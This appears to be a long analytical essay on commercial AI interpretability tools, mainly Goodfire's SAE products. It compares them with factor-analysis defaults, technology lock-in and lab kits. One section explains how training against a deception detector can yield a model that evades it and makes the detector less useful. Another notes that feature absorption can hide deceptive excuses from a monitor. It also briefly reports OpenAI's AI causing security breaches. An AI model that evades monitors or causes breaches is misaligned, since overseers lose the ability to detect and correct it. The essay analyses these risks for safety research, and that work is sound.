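A product can influence which questions its users ask, even if it does everything they want, because someone has already decided what kind of problem they have. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2022) looked for such decisions in 27 AI ethics toolkits by examining how each one described ethics, who was meant to do the work and what that work involved. These toolkits are collections of software, guides and exercises that help people notice and deal with ethical problems in AI systems, such as unfair treatment of some groups.

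The toolkits largely treated ethics as technical work for individual technical staff. Many also described fairness as a social problem and urged users to involve a wider range of people, but with few exceptions they gave no guidance on how to do that or how to deal with power inside an organisation. An engineer might learn how to measure whether a loan model rejects one group more often than another, but get no help persuading a manager to delay the launch. That help matters because, as earlier research by Madaio and colleagues found, pressure to ship products quickly discourages AI staff from raising ethical concerns.

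Wong and colleagues draw on earlier writing about toolkits, which warns that a kit can give the impression that it contains everything needed to solve a complex problem. An interpretability product could narrow a problem in this way. Someone using a tool like Ember to reduce a dangerous behaviour will probably look for a feature that represents it. Searching the feature catalogue would not reveal that the cause is how the developer rewarded the model during training, or that the best remedy is a rule about who can halt a release, though either may be true.

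Wong and colleagues analysed the toolkits' designs, though, and did not follow the people who used them, so an engineer may have ignored the framing and gone to talk to the manager anyway. They started from 57 candidates, most of them found through research papers and web searches in May and June 2021, and chose 27 for their variety, without trying to make the sample statistically representative. They also acknowledge that their own experience led them to look for gaps between companies' talk about ethics and what their staff do.

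The selection has another weakness for studying commercial products. The researchers dropped four candidates because they could not get enough information about them, and give paywalled services as an example. The study therefore mostly covers toolkits people could inspect for free, and even these presented ethics as a technical job. The study supports the mildest of the three claims about interpretability products, that tools influence which questions people ask. It also suggests that a toolkit can narrow a problem without anyone selling it.

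### The dispute over training with interpretability

The uses described so far mostly involve inspecting or adjusting an already trained model. Goodfire also wants to use interpretability during training, an approach it calls intentional design. This became the most contentious part of the company's work in 2026 because critics think it could damage the tools safety researchers rely on.

During training, a program shows a model an example, measures the model's error and computes a gradient, which indicates how to change the model's weights to reduce that error. The program normally applies all of that change or none of it. Goodfire wants to split the change into parts with readable labels, so that a developer can keep some of what an example would teach and discard the rest.

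The company demonstrates the first step with a text that does basic maths in pirate speech. For each SAE feature i, it computes a score:

aᵢ = average over tokens of hᵢ × ⟨vᵢ, g⟩

Here hᵢ is the feature's activation at a given token, vᵢ is the feature's direction in the model's activity, and g is the gradient at the same point. The inner product ⟨vᵢ, g⟩ is large when vᵢ and g line up. A large score therefore suggests that training on this text would affect the feature strongly. The scores pick out pirate speech, as hoped, but also encouraging language and transitional phrases that begin with "So", which have little to do with pirates or maths.

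With labels like these, a developer could turn a user's complaint about pirate speech into a change in training that removes the style but keeps the maths. Goodfire imagines that a language model might eventually do this for every example, using a written constitution to decide what the model in training should learn. Deleting the pirate part of the gradient, the obvious method, fails because the model learns another way to produce the same style. Goodfire states that other algorithms work, and groups them under the principle of not fighting the training process.

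Critics call this a version of "the most forbidden technique". Suppose a detector checks a model's activity for signs of deception, and training penalises the model whenever the detector flags any. Training may produce an honest model, or a deceptive one whose activity no longer triggers the detector. Because the detector flags neither, researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart.

Training a model against a detector can make the detector less useful, even if the model never develops a new way of evading it. Suppose a model gives 100 false answers in a test and a probe catches 90 of them. Training against the probe then eliminates 80 of the 90 it catches and none of the 10 it misses. The model now gives only 20 false answers, but the probe catches just half of them, down from 90%. This is a much better product for a customer who wanted fewer false answers, but safety researchers who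 relied on the probe now have a much worse check.

Goodfire replies by pointing to its work on hallucinations. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens whatever led to the highly rewarded ones. A linear probe supplied the reward by reading the activity of a frozen copy of the model, not the model being trained. Changes inside the trained model could therefore affect the reward only through the words it produced. Goodfire reports that this method worked well at removing hallucinations and held up over up to billions of tokens of training. The company was surprised that the probe could still detect hallucinations when applied to the trained model itself.

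That is good evidence against the claim that training always ruins a detector. But the essay gives no detection rates from before and after training, and in the worked example the probe could still detect false answers, just fewer of them. Hallucinations are also a convenient test case because people can look up the facts and notice if the probe has stopped working, while for hidden goals there might be nothing to look up.

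The two sides also disagree about whether choosing among parts of a gradient really differs from penalising a model whenever a detector flags it. People more sympathetic to Goodfire point out that the structure is different. Critics answer that the difference helps only if researchers can identify and correctly interpret every part, because training pressure will otherwise act through the parts they have missed. Claude's misleading labels for punctuation features give the critics some support.

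A more general defence starts from human compassion. People can feel distress just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so some of the brain's rewards seem to depend on a person's internal picture of the world. Compassion doesn't usually disappear with age, which suggests that rewards tied to internal signals can be stable under the right design. This is a reason to study such designs, but it doesn't establish that Goodfire has found one.

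Goodfire acknowledges "a real tension" between training with interpretability and using it as an independent check. It suggests training with one set of methods and testing with another. Training methods run constantly, so they have to be fast and use little compute, while a test before release can be slow and use much more. SAEs might be used for training, while testing might rely on AI agents that investigate a model at length, or on activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's internal activity.

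The company describes all these solutions as hypothetical for now and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a leading model. It also says that the most successful methods so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so an error in that assumption could weaken the training tools and the tests at the same time. Its example of a shared principle is superposition, which Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, now thinks the field misapplied to InceptionV1.

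Some critics suspect a commercial motive, which is plausible because a tool that improves training could give customers a better model, while an inspection before release can at best confirm that nothing is wrong. Even if separating training methods from testing methods works technically, customers may pay mainly for the training tools. The tests would then improve more slowly than the tools they are supposed to check.

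Having an incentive doesn't show that Goodfire acted on it, though. SiliconANGLE reported in February 2026 that the company had just raised $150 million. That doesn't suggest a shortage of money drove the decision, but the prospect of sales may still have encouraged it. Goodfire says that others are racing toward superintelligence, so it wants to speed up the development of alignment methods that will still work on larger models. It denies that it is trying to build AI that improves itself.

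### Why customers might help

Customers may improve interpretability research more than they distort it. A researcher can publish a convincing account of what happens inside a model without anyone having to rely on it, whereas customers do rely on it and will stop paying if it turns out to be wrong. In Goodfire's pirate experiment, the scores stayed high while the astronomy content deteriorated. A customer who needed that content would have complained quickly.

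If a plain instruction to the model works as well as a catalogue of thousands of features, paying customers will use the instruction. Academic researchers can make the same comparison, but a researcher who has spent a year on the catalogue has less reason to want the answer. Customers' preference for simpler methods should benefit even people who care only about safety, because a method that loses to a simple alternative on an easy problem is unlikely to help much on a hard one.

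Goodfire makes a related argument for its training work. Machine learning advances when researchers find a measure that tracks what they care about and keep improving on it. Goodfire thinks most proposed interpretability benchmarks either measure stand-ins with no clear connection to important outcomes or demand abilities that are still far off. Intentional design offers a more direct test of whether the tools can make training produce the desired result, so progress in understanding should show up as better control.

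This would give the field something it has lacked, but control can improve without much understanding, as it did with pirate speech. A vendor that measures success by control has less reason to find out why a side effect happens, at least until it affects something a customer cares about.

Researchers can also want practical tests without having something to sell. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has turned toward practical problems too, so Goodfire's similar shift may partly reflect what interpretability researchers more broadly have concluded about their field.

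Revenue and investment can also pay for research that no customer would order. Goodfire announced a fellowship programme for interpretability research in October 2025, and it gave away the SAEs behind Ember. Its researchers later argued that neurons can be easier to interpret than the field had believed, which undercuts the main reason for using SAEs. A company that chose its research to support its first product would have had little reason to publish that argument. But Goodfire had moved on to Silico by then, so the argument did it less harm than it would have when Ember was new.

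Customers in one field may pay for tools that safety researchers need in another. Goodfire wants to extract new scientific knowledge from models of subjects such as the genome, and it expects to invest substantially in interpretability agents to do so. It also proposes using the same kind of agents to independently test models trained with interpretability. A drug company could therefore fund a safety tool that no safety researcher could have afforded. The tool might still need a lot of extra work, because training a language model against an interpretability method may make the model harder to inspect, and an agent would not face that difficulty with a DNA model trained the ordinary way.

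### OpenAI's interest in buying the company

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Meanwhile, chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, The Information reported. OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, at least four times investors' valuation of it in February.

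These talks are the clearest sign so far that a safety question can attract paying customers. A company may see little reason to pay for an explanation of a behaviour until it causes an accident, and may then want one urgently. But demand will tend to follow the last incident, so there may still be no customers for work on dangers that have not yet caused one.

Altman's interest also went beyond finished products. The discussions concerned a possible acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, and Altman was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher. Cammarata's recent work on neurons is basic research with no obvious customer. If that kind of work can help attract a multibillion-dollar offer, a vendor has a financial reason to do it as well as a scientific one.

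An acquisition would also have changed whose questions Goodfire answers. A vendor owned by one AI developer can concentrate on that developer's problems instead of having to look for needs that many customers share. Other AI companies might have hesitated to show their models to a competitor's subsidiary. Goodfire's backing from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, would have made the position even more awkward.

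Goodfire works inside OpenAI as an outside assessor, which keeps the two companies formally separate. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Such rules can address conflicts that people must declare, such as a recent job or a financial stake. They are less suited to a vendor's wish to keep a large customer, which could affect what it chooses to investigate without anyone breaking a rule.

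## Default settings and standard methods that persist

A vendor also chooses its tool's default settings. If most users keep a default, the vendor has chosen their method for them, and that method can stay in use after the reasons for choosing it no longer apply. The closest historical parallel is factor analysis, which psychologists have run in commercial statistics packages for decades. Like an SAE, factor analysis takes a large set of numbers and looks for a more meaningful set behind them.

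### A standard recipe in psychology

Suppose a psychologist asks 500 people 20 questions. People who enjoy parties also tend to enjoy meeting strangers, so a single trait, sociability, may influence both answers. Exploratory factor analysis looks for hidden variables like this, called factors, which could explain the correlations between answers. The psychologist has to choose a mathematical model, how many factors to keep and how to make them easy to interpret.

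Many psychologists made all three choices the same way. Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, describe the recipe, which some of its users affectionately called "Little Jiffy":

1. Run a principal components analysis. It builds weighted sums of the answers, called components, that capture as much of the variation in the answers as possible.
2. Keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1. The eigenvalue is the amount of variation a component captures, on a scale where each question contributes 1.
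3. Apply varimax rotation. Infinitely many versions of the components fit the data equally well, and a rotation selects one that is easy to read, ideally with each question strongly tied to only one component. Varimax also keeps the components uncorrelated.

Statisticians object to all three steps. A person's answer to a question depends partly on traits that also affect their other answers, and partly on influences specific to that question, including error. Factor analysis estimates these parts separately, while principal components mix them. The eigenvalue rule comes from a proof about the minimum number of factors in a whole population when the model fits perfectly, but researchers apply it to samples and treat the minimum as the actual number. Varimax keeps the factors uncorrelated, but psychological traits are usually correlated.

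The damage is easiest to see when the right answer is known. *Derivation of theory by means of factor analysis* (Armstrong, 1967) describes a fictional analyst, Tom Swift, who measures 63 metal boxes in 11 ways. All 11 measurements depend on five properties: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. Little Jiffy produced three components, which Swift named compactness, intensity and shortness. They accounted for 90.7% of the variation, so the analysis looked like a success, but "intensity" had merged density with cost per pound. When Swift added nine more measurements, such as hardness and melting point, the same method produced five components, including "impressiveness" and "transference".

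Armstrong took this as a warning against using factor analysis without a theory. Preacher and MacCallum blame the settings. They repeated the analysis on a reconstruction of the data, in which the fourth component had an eigenvalue of 0.53, so the rule excluded it. Two better tests indicated four factors. With proper factor analysis and a rotation that allows correlations, the four factors were thickness, width, length, and density combined with cost. The correlations among the three size factors were 0.42 to 0.65, and varimax would have forced them to zero. Density and cost still shared a factor, partly because Swift had measured too few variables that depended on either.

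Preacher and MacCallum also tried both approaches on real data from 24 mental tests taken by 145 Illinois schoolchildren around 1937. Little Jiffy kept five components because the fifth had an eigenvalue of 1.014, just above the cutoff of 1. The better method found four factors, which resembled four of the five components, so a researcher using Little Jiffy would have reported one extra mental ability.

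### Half a century of objections

In 1999 Fabrigar, Wegener and colleagues published a survey of 217 papers from two psychology journals, covering 1991 to 1995. About half of the analyses used principal components even though the aim was to find hidden variables, according to East Carolina University's *Review of Article on Use of Exploratory Factor Analysis*. The objection to principal components was by then more than half a century old. Researchers often did not explain how they chose the number of factors, and those who did most often cited the eigenvalue rule. Varimax accounted for 53% of the rotations.

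The East Carolina review suggests the reason may simply be that these were the defaults in SPSS, a commercial statistics package. Users could run a factor analysis by pointing and clicking, without understanding the method. Parallel analysis, one of the better ways to choose the number of factors, was missing from the major programs.

But psychologists had reasons besides SPSS's defaults to use Little Jiffy. Watkins points to poor training as well as software. Only half of doctoral psychology programmes offered even half a semester on factor analysis. Researchers also copied methods from published papers, and those methods were often poor. No study cited here compares similar researchers who had different defaults, so these studies don't show how much of Little Jiffy's popularity came from SPSS.

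The harm may also have been modest. Fabrigar and colleagues asked authors for their data so that they could test other settings, and most did not provide it. In the data they did get, a rotation that allowed correlations often gave a slightly clearer result, but the overall pattern was almost always the same as with varimax. Perhaps people kept using a poor default partly because it rarely changed their conclusions. (Authors who were willing to share may also have been the more careful ones.)

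Psychologists eventually changed some of their habits. *Exploratory factor analysis* (Goretzko, Pham and Bühner, 2019) reviewed 304 analyses published between 2007 and 2017. Use of varimax had fallen to 8.9%, and 71.4% used a rotation that allows correlated factors. The eigenvalue rule was still the most common way to choose the number of factors, at 55.6%, but only 10.5% relied on it alone.

The fall in varimax is probably smaller than it looks. Goretzko and colleagues used different journals, which specialise in building psychological tests, and left out every analysis based on principal components. This excluded anyone still following the whole recipe, and it means the study can't show whether the use of principal components declined. Principal components were still the SPSS default in 2023, according to the blog post *SPSS defaults that can lead you astray when performing exploratory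 factor analysis* (2023).

Papers that cited Fabrigar's survey used better methods. All of them used a rotation that allows correlations, and 88% used parallel analysis, compared with 42.1% in the full sample. Reading the survey may have improved researchers' methods, or those who already cared about methods may have been more likely to read it.

### How an early lead can decide the winner

The economist W. Brian Arthur published a model in 1989 of how a worse technology can beat a better one. Its main assumption is increasing returns, meaning that each new user makes a technology more valuable to the next. Statistical methods plausibly work this way, because a popular method has more tutorials, more colleagues who can help and more reviewers who will accept it without question.

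Suppose researchers choose between methods A and B. For half of them, A is worth 10 and B is worth 7. For the other half, A is worth 7 and B is worth 12. Each earlier user of a method adds 1 to its value for everyone. Researchers arrive one at a time in random order, pick whichever method is then worth more to them, and stay with it. B is better overall because, if everyone used the same method, B would be worth 1 more on average than A.

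Suppose A happens to take an early lead of 8 users to 2. The next researcher prefers B. But A is now worth 7 + 8 = 15 to this person and B only 12 + 2 = 14, so the researcher picks A. That increases A's lead, and every later researcher picks A too.

If the first four researchers had all preferred B, B would have won instead, because even a researcher who prefers A would then have valued B at 7 + 4 = 11 and A at 10. In general, A wins if it gets 6 users ahead before B gets 4 ahead. If each kind of researcher is equally likely to arrive next, A has a 4 ÷ (4 + 6), or 40%, chance of winning because of who arrives first, even though it is the worse method.

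A default setting can give a method the early lead without any luck. If a package comes set to method A and its first six users leave the setting alone, A has already become the standard, whatever they would have preferred.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that harmful lock-in has rarely been demonstrated outside such models. They examined the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard, and found little good evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was better. In their view, a critic who calls an outcome a failure has to show that people could have known about a better option at the time and would have gained by switching, even after the cost of the switch.

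They also point out that whoever owns a better technology has a reason to pay people to try it. In the example, a discount slightly above 1 would have kept the eleventh researcher with B. The discount has to be larger if the owner waits, and once A leads by 50 users, it has to exceed 45 for someone who prefers B.

Little Jiffy meets part of their test, since statisticians had published better options. It is less clear that users would have gained much from switching, because the results changed little in Fabrigar's reanalysis. Nobody owned the better rotations, so nobody had a commercial reason to persuade psychologists to use them. A vendor that develops a better interpretability method does have that reason, so vendors could help end lock-in as well as cause it.

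### What a packaged SAE decides for its user

Barez and colleagues mention that Elman also applied principal components to a small neural network in 1991, to follow its activity as it read sentences word by word. SAEs come from a different tradition, sparse coding, but they have a similar problem. There are many ways to split a model's activity into parts, and the settings determine which split the user sees.

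The weight β, which sets how heavily training penalises active features, can hide a faint concept. If a single concept is present with strength s and the SAE records it with strength h, training minimises

(s − h)² + βh

The best value is h = s − β/2, or zero if that would be negative. With β set to 0.4, the SAE records a concept of strength 1 as 0.8 and one of strength 0.15 as zero. A user who sees no active feature can't tell whether the concept was absent or weak. The eigenvalue rule similarly discarded a real dimension of Swift's boxes because it was too small.

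The penalty can also change what a feature means. Suppose all text about animals produces activity of length 1 in one direction, and text about dogs adds activity of length 1 at right angles to it. Suppose also that every feature's direction has length 1, as SAE designers usually require. An SAE could represent text about dogs with an "animal" feature and a "dog" feature, for a total size of 2. It could also rebuild the same activity with one combined feature pointing halfway between them, for a size of √2 (about 1.41). The penalty therefore favours a dog feature that includes the animal part, and an animal feature that stays inactive for dogs.

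Interpretability researchers call this feature absorption, and Barez and colleagues list it among the ways SAEs fail. In safety work, a feature labelled "deception" could stay inactive whenever the model outputs a made-up excuse, because excuses have their own feature. Someone monitoring only the deception feature would miss all of these excuses.

The dictionary size, or number of features, affects how finely the SAE divides concepts. A small dictionary may use one feature for dogs, cats and horses, while a large one may split dogs by breed. A claim that a model has or lacks a feature for some concept therefore depends partly on the dictionary size chosen before training.

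The training text matters because a dictionary has room for only a limited number of features. Suppose two concepts are equally strong when they appear, but one appears once in a thousand tokens and the other once in a million. Omitting the first adds a thousand times as much to the total error, so training will usually give it a feature first. Many behaviours that worry safety researchers are rare in ordinary text, so a vendor that trains on ordinary chat may unintentionally leave them out of the dictionary.

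The choice of layer limits what an SAE's dictionary can contain. An SAE at layer 50 can't show an intermediate step that the model completes and discards by layer 30. Labels then determine which features users can find, because a feature with the wrong label is very hard to find through a product's search box.

Even with all these settings fixed, the result depends on the seed, a value that determines the random numbers from which training starts. In 2025 Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in the seed. When two SAEs with about 131,000 features each were trained on activity from one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both. SAEs with the penalty described above were more stable than those with a newer design that fixes the number of active features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but that researchers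 should not treat it as a complete list of the features the model really uses.

Customers who use a packaged sparse autoencoder (SAE) can't see how much its features depend on the random seed, because the vendor trains it once and gives everyone the same copy. Two research groups could find the same feature in the vendor's catalogue and take their agreement as confirmation, although an SAE trained with another seed might not contain it. Researchers who train their own SAEs are more likely to notice this variation.

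Plausible features also offer little reassurance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note that SAEs, probes and several other methods can produce believable explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Their title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives, which takes more work than reading a feature's label.

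### SAEs lose to simpler methods

SAEs quickly became the standard method. By mid-2024 they worked on models with billions of parameters, and Goodfire launched Ember that December. SAEs also had the kind of advantages Arthur attributes to an early leader, including free collections of trained SAEs, a public website for browsing features and many papers to copy. This made them a good candidate for lock-in in interpretability.

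In January 2025 Wu, Arora and colleagues released AxBench, a test of methods for steering models and detecting concepts in them. For steering, asking the model in the prompt worked best. For detection, the best method was to take a model's average activity on text with a concept and subtract its average on text without it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were not competitive at either task.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also from 2025, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested SAEs in conditions that should have been more favourable. They trained classifiers where examples were scarce, labels were wrong, one class was much rarer than the other, or the test data differed from the training data. An SAE's ready-made concepts should help most when there is little good data to learn from. Classifiers using SAEs did best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no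 consistent improvement.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result on a safety problem, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Linear probes on the model's raw activity were nearly perfect, even on kinds of request absent from their training data. Probes restricted to one SAE feature could not fit the training examples. Probes using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team announced that it would make SAE research a lower priority.

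Goodfire's staff told Latent Space that, in their own work, SAE features sometimes did worse than classifiers trained on raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data. Goodfire's customers were paying for similar tasks.

In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to solving specific problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI. They now wanted to choose problems where interpretability researchers have an advantage and to measure progress on test tasks. For these tasks, the paper recommends "method minimalism", which means starting with prompting, probing, steering or reading a model's written reasoning, and inventing something more complicated only after those fail. The podcast host Robert Wiblin,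 summarizing an interview with Nanda, described sparse autoencoders as the field's biggest bet and said they fell short of early expectations.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes the new approach for keeping interpretability's tools while judging them by whether they improve a chosen score. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that people can almost never predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying.

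The comparisons also covered only concepts that researchers already knew to look for. This bias matters for the choice of research questions because an SAE can turn up a concept that nobody had thought of. That ability is hard to score without an answer key. The decline of SAEs as detectors may be justified, but these results provide little evidence about their value for exploration.

### Goodfire changes its mind about neurons

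Goodfire built its first product, Ember, around SAEs. The host of Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with chief executive Eric Ho, credits Ho's team in the introduction with disentangling superposition. According to AI Engineer, a conference organiser that had hosted a demonstration of Ember, Goodfire withdrew its SAE demo and API in February 2026, about 14 months after the product's launch.

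By then its researchers were more interested in geometry, as the company's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath explain in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026). An SAE treats each concept as a separate direction, but some concepts have a shape. Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that certain language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. An SAE might split that circle into seven features, and a list of those features wouldn't show that Sunday is next to Monday.

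In October 2026, Cammarata argued that researchers could often skip the decomposition and study the neurons themselves. The field's most famous example of a neuron that seemed to mix unrelated concepts responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape that both have in common.

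Cammarata proposes that a neuron in a language model grows by adding related meanings, much as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron responded to two unrelated things.

In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata's team estimated that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and the team does not yet understand about 2 to 4%. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. The models, tools and scoring all changed between the two projects, so it isn't possible to tell from these figures how much each change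 contributed to the difference. Cammarata warns that the new percentages depend on what counts as one job.

In one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that responds to the Titanic appeared to have several unrelated functions. Many of these turned out to be cases where the word "boat" was about to appear. The tool did not reveal this connection because it used only the text before each point. Changing that one setting could have made the neuron's behavior look more coherent.

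*Media Monitor* gives the views of three other researchers, who were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford, a co-author of AxBench, considers the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks it gives the public an unrealistic picture because researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall outlook much. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

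Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. Knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how thousands of neurons together produce a decision.

The follow-up paper by Tigges and colleagues reports that switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026) raises a more specific problem with the paper by asking which prompts and documents Goodfire used. Safety researchers care most about unfamiliar situations, and neurons that look easy to interpret on ordinary text may not on gibberish, jailbreaks or patterns the model has to learn within the prompt. testingthewaters suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.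 Studying neurons instead of SAEs removes the need to choose a dictionary size and seed, but somebody still has to choose the text.

### Did interpretability escape lock-in?

Interpretability teams have moved away from established methods much faster than psychologists gave up varimax. DeepMind's team stopped focusing on SAEs ten months after Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and Goodfire withdrew its own SAE product less than a year after that. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said it was moving away from its long-standing aim of breaking models down into understandable parts, in favour of work that can help safety within 6 to 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives several reasons for the change, including the need to investigate misbehaviour by current models and the worry that models' written reasoning will reveal less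 of their thinking.

This is decent evidence that a field doesn't automatically get stuck with a popular tool. It also fits Liebowitz and Margolis's account, because simple tests showed that an alternative worked better, and the alternative was easy to adopt. A researcher with labelled examples can train a linear probe in minutes, without persuading anyone else to change.

But the people who changed course were specialists at well-funded organisations, and many of them had helped develop SAEs. They are like the statisticians in the earlier story, who rejected Little Jiffy long before ordinary psychologists did. Lock-in is more likely among non-specialists, such as a safety researcher who wants to check one model and uses whatever method the tool offers. Little is known about what those users did after 2025.

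The field is also very young. In Arthur's model, a method that is only a few users ahead is easy to leave. SAEs had been the standard for about two years at most, too short a time for a generation of students to learn them as the only method or for journal reviewers to spend a career expecting them. Researchers may have left SAEs quickly mainly because few had settled into using them, which would make the exit weak evidence of how easily an established field would change.

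A shared assumption, rather than a tool, could also have caused lock-in. Cammarata and colleagues first presented superposition in 2020, using a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says that this was the only such circuit they ever saw, and knows of no other published example. If the new reading of that circuit is right, much of the field built on a misread example for about six years, while changing its tools several times. Potts and Hilton are sceptical of that reading, and if they are right, there may have been no such mistake.

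Commercial packaging has no clear effect on how long defaults last. SPSS kept an old default for decades, while Goodfire removed its SAEs from sale within 14 months, so customers could not keep using its hosted version. A vendor that runs a tool on its own computers can quickly end a bad standard or replace a good one. Comparing Ember's users with people who ran free copies of its SAEs could show which of these effects matters more for safety research, if the comparison also covered the months after Ember closed.

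## Analysis steps hidden inside the product

Users can change a default setting if they know it exists, but many products also contain steps that users never see. A method is black-boxed when people use its output without inspecting its steps. Sometimes they could inspect the steps but lack the time or interest, and sometimes the vendor keeps the steps secret. Publishing the steps ends the secrecy but does little for people who lack the time or interest to read them.

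Hiding a method's steps inside a product can still be worthwhile. Suppose a laboratory procedure takes three hours by hand and fails in 10 of 100 runs. The person doing it notices 9 of those failures because something looked wrong along the way. A kit does the same job in one hour and fails in only 2 of 100 runs, but its user can't watch the steps and notices only one of the failures. With either method, one failure per 100 runs goes unnoticed, but the kit saves 200 hours of work over those runs.

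The trade-off gets worse if many users fail in the same way. Ten people working by hand tend to make different mistakes, so comparing their results often exposes an error. But if a manufacturer puts the wrong chemical in a batch of kits, every laboratory using that batch gets the same wrong result, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

### The plasmid prep

By the early 1990s, suppliers had begun selling kits for the plasmid prep, the chore of extracting plasmids from bacteria. Manuals set out the correct steps, but the sociologists Kathleen Jordan and Michael Lynch spent time in genetic engineering laboratories to see what people did in practice, and published a book chapter about it in 1992. A newsletter essay, *The Plasmid Prep by Kathleen Jordan and Michael Lynch*, retells their main stories.

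The head of one laboratory ordered everyone to follow a supply company's protocol exactly, and the results were acceptable. The group later discovered that one technician, who was getting "superb" results in two hours instead of three, had been leaving out two steps by mistake. The others adopted the shorter version and kept teaching it after the technician left. If the supplier had combined those steps in one premixed solution, the technician could not have made the mistake, and the laboratory would not have learned that the steps were unnecessary.

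Variation also caused problems. Edward, a new postdoctoral researcher, asked nine colleagues to demonstrate their technique. Each did it differently, none followed the manual, and nobody could give him a sensible reason for the differences. The written procedure kept failing for him until at some point it started working, which he could only describe as a kind of magic. A kit might have spared him a lot of trouble. It would also have made results easier to compare, because "we used the standard prep" would have meant the same thing in every laboratory.

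These stories suggest that people can believe they share a standard procedure while each does something different. We can learn little from them about how buying a kit changes someone's work, because they come from a few laboratories and mention kits only in passing.

Jordan and Lynch went on to study the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying chosen stretches of DNA. A grant summary on Grantome describes companies turning this specialist technique into an easy-to-use "black box" for medical facilities, forensic laboratories and research groups.

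### What Affymetrix kept secret

Someone who buys a plasmid kit can usually find out what each step is for, but Affymetrix's first gene chip customers could not, because the company withheld a crucial detail.

A gene chip measures how active thousands of genes are at once. It holds short strands of DNA at known positions. Biologists call these strands probes too, but they are unrelated to chemical probes or linear probes. A researcher washes labelled genetic material from a cell over the chip, and the material sticks to matching strands. A brighter spot means a more active gene. Affymetrix used several pairs of DNA probes per gene. One strand in each pair matched the gene exactly, while the other had one wrong letter, to measure how much material stuck by accident. The company's software subtracted the second reading from the first and combined the pairs into one number per gene.

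That number can hide an outlier. Suppose five pairs for one gene give differences of 90, 100, 100, 110 and 1,100. The last pair is probably picking up some other gene. A plain average gives 300, while the middle value is 100. The problem is obvious from the five readings, but a biologist who sees only the average may report three times the real activity.

The subtraction also removed real signal, because most of what the imperfect strand picked up came from the target gene itself. For example, an exact strand might read 1,000, of which 800 comes from the gene and 200 is accidental. If the imperfect strand picks up the same 200 plus 300 from the gene, subtracting leaves 500 instead of 800. This does little harm when a biologist compares the same gene in two samples, as long as the imperfect strand always picks up the same proportion of the gene's signal. It can mislead a biologist who is comparing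 two different genes.

Academic statisticians responded by developing their own methods. *affy* (2004) describes a free software package that lets biologists access the brightness of each DNA probe and choose how to combine the readings. By then, some alternatives to the company's original procedure were already in wide use.

Affymetrix changed its own software too, and its technical note *New Statistical Algorithms for Monitoring Gene Expression on GeneChip® Probe Arrays* attributes the new version to customer input. The new version calculated p-values for whether a gene was active and whether its activity had changed, so users could see how uncertain a result was. Affymetrix later set up a programme for outside software companies, with 19 initial members, according to Drug Discovery News' *DIRECT GENOMIC DATA*.

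Researchers could not fix every fault using brightness readings alone. Affymetrix did not at first release the exact sequences of its DNA probes. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2005) explain why the sequences matter in *Evolving gene/transcript definitions significantly alter the interpretation of GeneChip data*. The company had selected its probes using early maps of the genome, which biologists had since revised substantially. A probe assigned to one gene might actually match another, or none. Dai and colleagues identified several classes of such problems, offered a solution, and judged the effect on the interpretation of results to be profound.

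Suppose 6 of the 11 strands for gene A actually match gene B. Their readings may disagree with those of the other five, but a biologist can't find out why by averaging them. A biologist who has the sequences can compare each strand with the latest genome map and group the 11 by the gene they match, so the same chip gives better results than it did when it was made.

Affymetrix had a commercial reason to be open, because it sold chips and better free software made them more useful. An interpretability vendor whose product is the analysis may have less reason to be open, because customers who can see every step might copy the method and stop paying.

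### Brain scans of people at rest

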